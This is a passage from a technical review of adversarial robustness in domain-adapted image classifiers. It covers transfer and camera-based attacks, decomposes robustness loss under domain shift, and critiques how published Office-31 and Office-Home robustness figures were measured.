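Office-Home is a more realistic test. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) attacked classifiers for Art, Clipart, Product and Real World using a network and a generator trained only on ImageNet. The domains are small, so the victims had to build on a pretrained network. In one setting, every attack that relied on a surrogate and never queried the victim failed, so a shared ImageNet background does not guarantee transfer.

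No published experiment seems to have measured Amazon-to-Webcam transfer by using perturbations from an Amazon-trained network against a Webcam-trained one. A small experiment could do this by training two networks of the same design on Amazon and a third on half of the Webcam objects. Each would then serve as a surrogate, used to perturb images of the remaining objects and attack a separate Webcam network. The Webcam-trained surrogate would provide a fair comparison because it is also a different network from the target but involves no domain shift. Random noise of the same size would show how many predictions change without an attack. Repeating the experiment with a different architecture would separate the effect of the domain from that of the network.

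### Shared and domain-specific weaknesses

A simple inequality clarifies what has to carry over. Suppose an attacker wants the victim $h_b$ to answer with a chosen class $t$, and has a surrogate $h_s$. If the victim does not answer $t$ for a perturbed image $z$, then either the surrogate does not answer $t$ or the two networks disagree:

$$\Pr[h_b(z)\neq t]\;\le\;\Pr[h_s(z)\neq t]+\Pr[h_s(z)\neq h_b(z)]$$

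*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the last term with the largest disagreement between any two networks that do well on the task. Its attack, M3D, trains a generator against two surrogates that are trained to disagree on the perturbed images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, VGG-19 surrogates and a ResNet-152 victim, M3D caused the victim to predict the chosen class 68.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method. Designing the attack to account for differences between models removed much of the apparent protection from using a different architecture.

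These experiments use only ImageNet, and the theorem assumes that the surrogate and victim both perform well on the same task. An Amazon network that classifies webcam images poorly may not satisfy that assumption. It would also disagree with the Webcam network on many clean images, so the last term of the inequality could be large even without an attack.

Zhao and colleagues' trial on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with unknown training data, suggests that some weaknesses are widely shared. For five target classes, the service listed the class, or one close in meaning, among its ten suggestions for 23% to 61% of perturbed images. The 61% was for "bulldog", where "dog" also counted as a success. Zhao and colleagues don't report the rate for the unperturbed images, some of which may have shown dogs. But the attack reached 24% for "grey owl", compared with zero for the earlier method.

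The evidence suggests that networks share weaknesses when they have learned similar features, even if their classes differ. The results on birds, cars and aircraft support this most clearly. Attacks transferred less well from the X-ray network, which had learned features for a very different kind of image. They still worked better than random noise, in most cases clearly, but they changed less than half of VGG-19's predictions, compared with 86% or more for attacks built on ImageNet networks. The results for house numbers are closer to those for X-rays than to those for birds, cars and aircraft.

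Attacks should transfer relatively well between Amazon and Webcam classifiers, because they have the same classes and most start from the same ImageNet weights. The close agreement between attacks from DANN and CDAN fits this, although those networks were trained on images from both domains. It is therefore safer for a developer to assume that attacks built on a catalogue-trained surrogate will work to some extent, though the Office-Home failure leaves the question open.

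Adversarial training can block attacks that transfer easily between ordinary networks. Zhao and colleagues tested M3D on robust ImageNet networks from Salman and colleagues, trained with budgets of 0.5 and 1 (presumably on the 0–255 scale). With perturbations of 16/255, M3D made these networks predict the attacker's chosen class on 7.8% and 0.9% of images, respectively, compared with more than 92% for ordinary networks. At 32/255, the rates for the robust networks rose to 65.2% and 22.8%. Causing any mistake is easier than causing a chosen one, so the robust networks may have misclassified more images than these rates show.

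### Through a camera

The attacks on Office-31 and Office-Home change the image file after the camera has produced it, so they require an attacker who can intervene between the camera and the classifier. An attacker who can only present images to the camera has to print the perturbed picture or show it on a screen, and lighting, perspective, sensor noise and resizing then alter the perturbation.

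In the classic test, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean and perturbed ImageNet images, photographed the prints with a phone, and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier. Many of the perturbed images still fooled it. They also measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images that fooled the classifier as files but no longer did after being photographed. Perturbations from a single gradient step survived better than those from iterative attacks, which depend on subtler patterns. The attack that works best on digital files may therefore work less well on photographs.

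The experiment started from a picture of an object, but a webcam normally captures the object itself, and nobody can change the surface of a real mug pixel by pixel. Someone could hold a perturbed catalogue photograph of a mug up to the webcam, but that adds a second shift, from objects to prints of objects. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an attack's effect remains after capture by Office-31's webcam in either situation.

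A rough calculation suggests that resizing would weaken fine patterns. Shrinking a 640 by 480 webcam frame to 224 by 224 averages about six pixels into one. If each of the six carries a perturbation of 8/255 with an independent random sign, the average perturbation is typically about $(8/\sqrt{6})/255$, or 3/255, and blur and noise reduce its effect further. Averaging leaves a pattern unchanged if it is constant over larger blocks.

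But smoother patterns are often weaker attacks. Naseer and colleagues slightly blurred their generator's output before clipping it to a budget of 16/255. The fooling rate on an ordinary ResNet-152 fell from 98.9% to 93.6% for the generator trained on paintings, and from 98.7% to 87.7% for the one trained on comics. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests on the coarse tasks, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the same blurring raised victim models' accuracy under CDA from 66.0% to 77.8%.

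Blurring had the opposite effect against three networks that had been adversarially trained on perturbations from other networks. It raised the paintings generator's fooling rates from between 65% and 75% to between 76% and 85%. None of these images passed through a camera, but smooth patterns are the most likely to survive being photographed. A defence that appears to work well against finely detailed perturbations could therefore give less protection against attacks carried out in front of a camera.

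## How much of the lost robustness is lost accuracy, and what predicts it

A network that recognises fewer webcam images than catalogue images will also get fewer attacked webcam images right, even if the attack is no more effective on them. Robust accuracy can therefore fall because clean accuracy is lower, because the retained share (the fraction of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack) is lower, or both. The cause matters to developers because better adaptation may recover clean accuracy, while a lower retained share suggests that the defence works less well on the new images.

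### Splitting the loss

Robust accuracy $R$ equals clean accuracy $C$ times the retained share $q$. With subscripts $s$ for the source and $t$ for the target, the loss splits into two parts:

$$R_s-R_t=\underbrace{(C_s-C_t)\,q_s}_{\text{lower clean accuracy}}+\underbrace{C_t\,(q_s-q_t)}_{\text{lower retained share}}$$

The part labelled "lower clean accuracy" is the robustness the network would have lost if its retained share had stayed at the source level. The rest of the loss occurs because attacks succeed more often on images the network still recognises.

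In the Office-Home networks that Alhamoud and colleagues trained with PGD augmentation, accuracy under AutoAttack fell 18.3 points, from 52.3% to 34.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 72.0% to 52.2%, and the share of it retained under attack fell from 72.6% to 65.2%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 14.4 points (19.85 × 0.726), or nearly four-fifths of the lost robustness, and the lower retained share accounts for the other 3.9.

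This split involves an arbitrary choice. It multiplies the lost clean accuracy by the source's retained share and calculates the remainder from $C_t$. Using the target's retained share and $C_s$ would be equally valid, and gives similar results on Office-Home (12.9 and 5.3 points). The choice matters more when clean accuracy and retained share both fall a long way, so the table shows the range between the two calculations, in percentage points.

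The last two rows use figures from *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) for the most robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in that benchmark. The other rows are for PGD augmentation.

| Images | Robust accuracy lost | Lower clean accuracy | Lower retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 19.3 | 13.2–14.4 | 4.9–6.1 |
| VLCS | 11.6 | 7.2–7.8 | 3.9–4.5 |
| Office-Home | 18.3 | 12.9–14.4 | 3.9–5.3 |
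| TerraIncognita | 48.9 | 6.3–32.5 | 16.4–42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 26.3 | 10.1–13.1 | 13.2–16.2 |
| ImageNet, best network | 36.2 | 17.0–25.1 | 11.2–19.2 |

On TerraIncognita, robust accuracy fell by 48.9 points. If the split is calculated with the source's retained share, 32.5 points come from lower clean accuracy and 16.4 from the lower retained share. With the target's retained share, the split is 6.3 and 42.5. Ratios avoid this dependence because robust accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the retained share. At an unseen camera location, clean accuracy was 38% of its source level and the retained share was 19% of its source level, so the attack's greater success contributed more to the loss. On Office-Home, the corresponding figures are 72% and 90%, so lower clean accuracy contributed more.

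For the best CIFAR-10 network, lower clean accuracy explains about half of the lost robust accuracy, or 13 points, when calculated with the source's retained share. At the unseen hospital, it explains only about 3 of the 22 points lost, the opposite extreme from Office-Home.

The split describes the loss but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose that every correctly classified image has a margin, the smallest perturbation that would change the network's answer, and that a domain shift reduces every margin by exactly the attacker's budget. The newly misclassified images are those that an attack could already have caused the network to misclassify, so these errors don't reduce robust accuracy. All of the lost robustness comes from images that the network still classifies correctly but that have become vulnerable to attack. Clean accuracy on the target would then equal robust accuracy on the source,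 and on Office-Home the two happen to be 52.2% and 52.3%.

That match may be a coincidence, and nobody can track a single image through the shift because the source and target contain different images. But it shows that the 14.4 points and the 3.9 could share a cause. For example, features that fit the new domain less well can push some images over the decision boundary and leave others closer to it. Better adaptation might then improve both clean accuracy and the retained share.

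### Amazon and Webcam

Robust accuracy on Office-31 is usually much higher on A→W than on W→A. For SRoUDA, which corrects its pseudo-labels during training, Huang and colleagues list 84.7% on A→W and 57.4% on W→A. SRoUDA retains 88% and 86% of its clean accuracy under attack, which implies clean accuracies of about 96% and 67%. Nearly all of the 27-point gap therefore comes from clean accuracy, so the gap doesn't show that catalogue photographs are harder to defend than webcam shots.

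Not all published Office-31 figures are reliable, but two other groups found the same thing. Yin and colleagues' networks trained on plain pseudo-labels retained 86% on A→W and 87% on W→A, and Zhang and colleagues' source-trained SRDC networks retained 67% on both.

A→W and W→A differ in their training data as well as their test images. On W→A, the labels come from the much smaller Webcam domain, so lower clean accuracy is expected. A perfect defence that left clean accuracy unchanged would add about 9 points to SRoUDA's robust accuracy on W→A. Raising clean accuracy to the A→W level would add about 25 points if the model retained the same share of it under attack.

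The pattern does not hold for every network. Source-trained ADDA networks retained 21% on A→W and 12% on W→A, so they were worse at both recognising catalogue images and resisting attacks on them. The undefended CDAN network of Huang and colleagues retained 26% on A→W and 60% on W→A. But their attack was probably weak, so these shares may reflect how well it worked on each pair more than any property of the domains.

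### Predicting robustness from source images

A developer would like to know how robust a network will be on webcam images before deploying it. Alhamoud and colleagues found that networks that were more robust on the source domains were also more robust on the unseen one, but they compared only a few defences. Li and colleagues tested the relationship on 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained on a single source dataset. The 706 included 56 ImageNet networks and 635 CIFAR-10 networks trained against perturbations limited in either the change to each pixel value or the Euclidean length.

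The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts. Eight are alternative test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and the other 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Running AutoAttack on every combination would have taken too long, so the benchmark uses MM5, which is about 32 times as fast. On the ordinary test sets, MM5's results were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's.

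Averaged over the dataset shifts, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a limit per pixel value, by 20 points for those trained with a Euclidean limit, and by 27 points for ImageNet networks. The drop varied widely between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 networks with the pixel limit, it was 30 points for fog, 32 for a change in contrast, and 38 for a set of artistic renditions.

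Despite the size of these losses, they were regular. For the CIFAR-10 networks with the pixel limit, a straight line fits the relationship between robust accuracy on the source and average robust accuracy under shift:

$$R_t\approx 0.71\,R_s-5.2$$

The line has an $R^2$ of 0.99, so it accounts for 99% of the variation in shifted robustness among the networks. On ImageNet, $R^2$ is 0.96. The fits exclude the weakest networks, whose clean and robust accuracy add up to less than 110.

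Clean accuracy on the source is a much worse predictor of shifted robustness. It accounts for only 12% of the variation among the same CIFAR-10 networks, though it accounts for 75% on ImageNet. Measuring a network's accuracy on ordinary source images therefore can't replace measuring its robustness to attacks on those images.

Earlier research had found linear trends in clean accuracy. According to the OODRobustBench project page, this does not imply a similar trend in robustness, because accuracy and robustness usually trade off against each other. RobustBench, a leaderboard of adversarially trained networks, had also found linear relationships in robustness, but from 39 networks of similar design and three CIFAR-10 shifts.

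The most robust networks lose the most points under dataset shift, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns from better source robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network lost 26 points, while the least robust network in their main comparison, excluding two trained only against corruptions, lost 18. But the best network kept a slightly larger share of its source robustness, 63% compared with 59%. On a straight line with a slope of 0.71, each extra point of source robustness adds about 0.7 points under shift, so the returns are constant rather than diminishing.

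Extending the lines to a network with perfect source robustness predicts a ceiling on robustness under dataset shift of 66% or 71% on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of budget, and 43% on ImageNet. The ImageNet prediction is a long extrapolation, since the most robust ImageNet network had 59.8% source robustness. The conference version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), also reports verifying that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. But the ceiling is a forecast for networks trained as these were, without any images from the new domain, so we can infer little from it about methods that train on unlabelled target images.

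### Networks that depart from the line

Even a very good fit leaves differences that matter in practice. Two ImageNet networks in the benchmark, a ViT-B and an XCiT-L12, had almost the same source robustness (48.3% and 47.9%), but their robustness under shift was 20.4% and 15.8%.

Architecture may explain part of this. Among networks from one research group, a ViT-B was 1.5 points more robust under shift than the line predicts, and a ResNet-152 was 1.3 points less. Extra training data helped mainly by improving source robustness. Adding synthetic images raised one CIFAR-10 architecture's robustness from 57.2% to 66.2% on the source and from 35.9% to 42.8% under shift, and the architecture was within a point of the line both with and without them.

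Noise produced the largest exceptions. One published CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of robustness when the test images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other versions of the same training method did not have this problem, so the cause seems to be specific to one training run or implementation. Networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two elaborate schemes for altering training images, also did unusually badly on noisy images.

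Source robustness is also less informative when all the candidates are strong. Across the CIFAR-10 networks with the pixel limit, it accounts for 86% of the variation in robustness under Gaussian noise. This fell to 35% when Li and colleagues excluded the networks they had trained themselves, which were generally weaker than those from published work. Source robustness still accounted for 97% of the variation in average robustness over all the dataset shifts. Images in Office-31's Webcam domain have visible noise, so a developer choosing between several good networks for such a camera should test them on noisy images rather than rely on their source ranking.

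### From ImageNet to ObjectNet

The closest large-scale equivalent to the shift from catalogue to webcam is the shift from ImageNet's web photographs to ObjectNet. People took ObjectNet's photographs in their own homes, following instructions that randomised the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. Li and colleagues used the 104 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that match ImageNet classes, with a random sample of 5,000 of the 17,200 images.

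Of the other three alternative test sets for ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A contains pictures chosen because ordinary ResNet-50 networks misclassify them. For comparison, the table gives the slope and $R^2$ of each line fitted to robust accuracy. It also gives the robust accuracy, in percent, that each line predicts for the benchmark's most robust ImageNet network and for a network with perfect source robustness.

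| Test set | Slope | $R^2$ | Most robust network | Perfect source robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 45 | 78 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.95 | 26 | 49 |
| ObjectNet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 12 | 24 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.023 | 0.65 | 1 | 2 |

A network that is 10 points more robust on ImageNet is about eight points more robust on new web photographs but only three points more robust on ObjectNet. According to the fitted lines, the most robust network would have 27% clean accuracy on ObjectNet and 12% under attack, compared with 78.9% and 59.8% on ImageNet. The share of its clean accuracy that survives attack would fall from 76% to 43%. Lower clean accuracy would account for between 22 and 39 of the 48 points of robustness lost, depending on whether the calculation uses the 43% or the 76% share.

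These results are much less encouraging than those on Office-Home, even though the network started out far more robust. The shift greatly reduces both clean accuracy and the proportion of correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

ObjectNet images are probably harder to classify than those from an ordinary webcam. ObjectNet deliberately includes unusual rotations and viewpoints, whereas a mug on a desk usually stands upright. The networks were also not adapted using unlabelled target images, and such adaptation can bring clean accuracy on A→W above 90%. Part of the difference in results may also come from the choice of classes, since the ImageNet figures cover 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet figures cover 104.

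If one network is more robust than another on ImageNet, a developer can reasonably expect the same order on ObjectNet. But predicting how robust a network will be in a new domain requires the slope for that domain, which ranges from 0.023 to 0.82 across these four test sets. Estimating the slope takes several networks and labelled images from the new domain, and a developer who has those images could measure the chosen network's robustness directly by attacking it on them.

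### Visual similarity as a predictor

A measure of how much two domains look alike would be more convenient, because it needs no labels. Alhamoud and colleagues tried the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers commonly use to judge how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. A fixed network trained on ImageNet turns every image into a list of features. If the source features have mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and the target features have mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, the distance is

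$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_s-\mu_t\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2\,(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\Big)$$

FID is zero when the means and covariances match, and it grows as the two sets of features move apart or differ in spread.

The group found that FID did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over to the unseen domain. But the comparison used PACS, which has only four possible targets. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if FID were unrelated to robustness, it would rank the four targets in exactly the right order by chance one time in 24. The result rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one.

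The ImageNet test sets offer some independent support for the finding. ObjectNet, like most of ImageNet, consists of photographs, while ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions. ObjectNet would probably look more like ImageNet to a person, yet robustness carries over about twice as well to ImageNet-R. Clean accuracy explains only part of the difference, since the fitted lines imply that the most robust network would retain about 63% of its clean accuracy under attack on ImageNet-R and 43% on ObjectNet. Visual style may matter less than whether objects appear in their usual positions and surroundings. The comparison is informal because Li and colleagues did not measure similarity and the two test sets contain different classes.

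Similarity between domains may also predict lost accuracy better than it predicts the retained share. On Office-31, undefended networks recognise far more objects when both domains come from cameras than when one comes from Amazon. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the retained share was higher on the camera pairs with ADDA but not with SRDC, so its link to similarity may depend on the adaptation method.

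Office-Home would allow a better test than PACS, because its four domains form twelve source-target pairs. Researchers could compare FID separately with the loss of clean accuracy and with the fall in retained share, although pairs that share a domain would not be fully independent. Office-31 is too small for this. Standard FID uses 2,048 features per image, and 795 webcam images or 498 DSLR images are too few to estimate the covariance of those features properly.

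## Whether the published robustness figures can be compared

Robust accuracy depends on the test as well as the network, and the main papers used different tests. In the table, "true" labels means that the attack raised the loss for each image's real class rather than a predicted one. The last column shows whether the network was trained on the same target images used to test it.

| Paper | Budget | Attack | Backbone | Labels for the test attack | Test images in training |
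|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhamoud and colleagues | 2/255, 4/255 | AutoAttack | ResNet-50 | True | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | ResNet-50 | Presumably true | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2/255 | PGD, 20 steps; AutoAttack | ResNet-50 | True | No |
| Yin and colleagues | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | ResNet-50 | True | Unclear |
| Desale and colleagues | 2/255 (8/255 on VisDA-2017) | PGD, 20 steps | CLIP ViT-B/32 | True | Unclear |
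| Huang and colleagues | 0.1, about 26/255 | I-FGSM, 40 steps | ResNet-50 | True | Yes, all of them |

Differences in perturbation budget alone can reverse a ranking. On VisDA-2017, Wang and colleagues reported an average of 71.7% for DART-2024 under PGD-20 with a budget of 2/255, while Yin and colleagues reported 53.8% for MIRoUDA with a budget of 8/255. For DART-2024 at 8/255, Desale and colleagues list 51.2% on the synthetic-to-real task that Yin's group used, slightly less than MIRoUDA's result.

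Some papers mix perturbation budgets within a single comparison. Huang and colleagues list their own results at 26/255 beside figures copied from earlier papers, including MIRoUDA's at 8/255. Desale and colleagues give the training budget of SFT+RL as 8/255 in their text and 2/255 in their algorithm. If the network was trained at 8/255, it would have an advantage when tested at 2/255 over baselines trained only at 2/255.

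### When an attack raises accuracy

Robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. But a real attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations and returns one image, $\tilde{x}$. If the tester simply counts correct answers on these images, the result is

$$\Pr[h(\tilde{x})=y]=\Pr[h(x)=y]-\Pr[\text{right}\to\text{wrong}]+\Pr[\text{wrong}\to\text{right}]$$

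The last term should be close to zero, because an attack that uses the true labels pushes each image away from its real class and so should rarely correct a model's mistake.

Two results for CDAN with adversarial training break the rule that accuracy should not be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Huang and colleagues report 35.8% accuracy on clean images and 41.3% on attacked ones for D→A, and 45.4% and 46.4% for W→A. They tested on all 2,817 Amazon images, so for D→A, the model must have correctly classified at least 155 attacked images that it got wrong when they were clean. Under PGD, accuracy on D→A was even higher, at 47.9%.

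Huang and colleagues state that they used true labels to make the test images and predicted labels only to make the training images. Using predicted labels for the test images would easily explain this result, since pushing an image away from a wrong label can push it towards the right one.

The step size is a more likely contributor. Each of the 40 steps changed a pixel by 0.05, or about 13/255, which is more than the total change allowed in any other paper in the table. A gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so a step this large can overshoot and lower the loss. With a limit of 0.1, most pixels could also take only five values, which were the original value and that value plus or minus 0.05 or 0.1.

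It is also unclear which network the attack targeted. The paper's formula maximises the loss of "the UDA classifier", which could mean each defended network in turn or a single fixed network. If the group reused test images made against the undefended CDAN network, every other network faced only a transfer attack. That could explain the two odd results. It could also explain why DART-2025 kept 99% of its clean accuracy at such a large budget, especially if its training images came from the same fixed network. Attacking each final network directly would settle the question.

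The AutoAttack results contain similar anomalies, with higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. On Office-Home, DART-2025 with CDAN had 66.2% clean accuracy and 67.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on Art→Product, and 71.8% and 72.1% on Art→Real World. The standard AutoAttack code attacks only the images that the network already classifies correctly, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy in a single run. The clean and attacked figures probably come from different runs or from modified code.

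More than one group reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. With plain pseudo-label training, Yin and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 98.0% under attack on USPS→MNIST. For the "knife" class of VisDA-2017, the figures are 13.5% and 37.7%. They suggest that poor pseudo-labels may be the cause for knives, since only 19% were right. Poor pseudo-labels explain the low clean accuracy, but not why an attack with true labels would raise accuracy. Desale and colleagues report a smaller gap on the art-to-sketch pair of PACS, with 82.9% clean accuracy and 83.1% under attack.

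Identical accuracy on clean and attacked images is also suspicious. Huang and colleagues list a method called RAT with an Office-31 average of 87.7% on both, a figure they take from its original paper. On Office-Home, RAT has 69.7% on clean images and 69.3% on attacked ones. The Office-31 averages could match because the attack changed no answers, because it corrected as many mistakes as it caused, or because of a copying error. Without RAT's results for each pair or the details of its attack, the figure can't support a ranking. In the same table, DART-2025 combined with MDD also has equal figures, both 88.5%.

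### Undefended networks as a check on the attack

An undefended network should have almost no accuracy left at these budgets, so its score is a useful test of the attack. The table gives clean and attacked accuracy in percent, averaged over all source-target pairs.

| Paper | Network | Dataset | Attack and budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CDAN | Office-31 | I-FGSM, 26/255 | 88.2 | 34.7 |
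| Huang and colleagues | CDAN | Office-31 | AutoAttack, 26/255 | 88.2 | 12.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | CDAN | Office-31 | PGD-20, 8/255 | 88.3 | 3.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | CDAN | Office-Home | I-FGSM, 26/255 | 68.9 | 34.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | CDAN | Office-Home | AutoAttack, 26/255 | 68.9 | 18.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | CDAN | Office-Home | PGD-20, 8/255 | 69.1 | 12.4 |
| Desale and colleagues | DANN | Office-Home | PGD-20, 2/255 | 57.8 | 1.4 |
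| Wang and colleagues | DANN | Office-Home | PGD-20, 2/255 | 57.4 | 1.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | DANN | Office-Home | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 57.4 | 0.4 |

The two CDAN results on Office-31 are the fairest comparison because the dataset, adaptation method, backbone and clean accuracy all match. Huang and colleagues allowed perturbations three times as large and used twice as many attack steps, yet their network kept eleven times as much accuracy. On A→W, it kept 24.2%, while the network of Yin and colleagues kept none. A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so a thorough attack should have left the network of Huang and colleagues with less accuracy than the other. The two groups trained separate networks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A mistake about the scale of the budget would not explain it either, because undefended networks fail even at 2/255.

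The gap between 12.4% and 1.4% on Office-Home is harder to interpret. One group used CDAN and the other DANN, and their clean accuracies differ by 11 points, but the choice of method doesn't readily explain why the network attacked with the larger perturbation budget did better. On W→A, the one Office-31 pair where both undefended networks kept a substantial share of their accuracy under attack, Yin and colleagues measured 21.0% for DANN and 12.0% for CDAN, so DANN was the more robust of the two there. Their PGD attack may have missed some adversarial perturbations on Office-Home as well. The 1.4% and 1.5% are probably not independent measurements, since Desale's baselines closely match Wang's results.

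The I-FGSM attack worked on some networks. On A→D, it reduced an undefended UPA network to 2.2%, but CDAN only to 31.1%. A weak attack therefore doesn't lower every network's score equally and can change their ranking.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A network can defeat a gradient-based attack without being robust, by giving it a useless gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen when a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or adds random noise that changes the gradient on every run. It can also happen by accident in a very confident network. If $z_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$ and $p_j$ the resulting probability, the cross-entropy loss has the gradient

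$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}=p_j\quad (j\neq y)$$

When $p_y$ is almost 1, all these terms are almost zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so a small gradient would be enough with exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding errors can turn a small gradient into zeros or noise. The attack then fails, even though a small harmful perturbation may exist.

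In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Their warning signs include a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and accuracy that doesn't fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows. The undefended CDAN networks at 26/255 fit the second sign.

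Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove several ways in which a test can go wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they ran it on more than 50 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls, so the tester can't choose a bad one. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses no gradient. AutoAttack also uses a loss that doesn't vanish when the network is confident. In its simplest form, this is

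$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the network look much more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged.

For conventional defences, AutoAttack and PGD usually give similar results. In Wang and colleagues' Office-Home tests, every defended network lost less than two points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD-20. A large gap therefore suggests that PGD overestimated robustness. For CDAN with adversarial training on W→D, Huang and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy under PGD but 11.8% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed a successful perturbation on at least four in five images.

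AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, because it runs the same attacks on every network. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks that broke thirteen published defences, although the researchers who proposed those defences had tried to design adaptive attacks themselves. For example, MIRoUDA averages the predictions of two networks, so an adaptive attack on it should use the gradient of the average. Attacking only one of the two networks would overstate MIRoUDA's robustness.

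Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the usual AutoAttack test is unrealistic, because a budget of 8/255 produces changes so strong that simple detectors, and even people, can spot them almost every time. They found that other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Attacked images also became easier to detect at higher resolutions, which is relevant to Office-31 because its networks take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10.

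One reply is that an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it too, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Another reply is that the objection mostly concerns the budget, which the tester can lower. When Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 2/255, their undefended networks still failed. The objection is a good reason to report results at smaller budgets, but not to prefer an attack that misses perturbations within the budget. It also applies more strongly to tests at 26/255, where every pixel can change by a tenth of its full range.

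### Small test sets, wrong labels and model selection

Even with a perfect attack, small differences on Office-31 may mean little. One DSLR image changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when the test covers all 498, and some tests covered far fewer. MIRoUDA's 94.34% and 91.19% on A→W correspond to 150 and 145 correct answers out of 159, which is exactly a fifth of the Webcam domain. Its DSLR results fit a test set of 100 images, but the undefended network's 92.97% on A→D fits 463 correct answers out of 498, so Yin and colleagues seem to have tested their undefended and defended networks on different sets of images.

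The original SRoUDA results, which Yin and colleagues copy to two decimal places, suggest an even smaller test set. The DSLR figures of 91.94%, 85.48% and 88.71% match 57, 53 and 55 correct answers out of 62. A test set of that size would have two images per class, and each image would change the score by 1.6 points.

For a network with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points with 498 independent images, 6 points with 100, and 7.5 points with 62. The real margins are probably wider, because several images show the same object. On A→D, SRoUDA's 85.5% and MIRoUDA's 83.0% accuracy under attack are too close to rank.

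Testing on the training images also fails to show how a network would do on new ones. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a teacher on the true target labels of Office-31, and clean accuracy reached 100%, which shows only that the network could memorise the images. Their usual procedure never trains on true target labels, so the effect is smaller, but the network still trains on perturbed versions of the test images. Testing this way is reasonable for a fixed archive of pictures, but a webcam keeps producing new images, so its owner needs results on images the network has not seen.

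Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021), in *Adaptiope*, found ambiguous and incorrect labels in Office-31 and cleaned the dataset by hand. Errors in the Amazon domain affect W→A and D→A most directly, because those tasks are scored against the Amazon labels. If 5% of these labels were wrong, a perfect network would score only 95%, with or without an attack. Label errors therefore lower both clean and robust accuracy and should have little effect on the retained share. They may be one reason very different adaptation methods all reach only about 70% to 78% on Amazon, although the small source domains are another.

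Target labels can also influence which network a paper reports. Wang and colleagues tuned every method on labelled target images, and on Office-Home they chose the best of 20 random settings for each method. They describe this as an upper bound on what a developer without such labels could achieve. Zhang and colleagues chose their best network by its performance on the target training images, which presumably also required labels.

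Choosing a network by its score on the test images would be worse. If 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 100 images, the best of them will score about 95% on average, just by chance. Networks that share a design make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed many of the differences between published methods.

### A minimum protocol

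A tester should first check the attack by running it on the undefended network and raising the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so if a network for 31 equally common classes still gets more than about 3% right, the attack is faulty.

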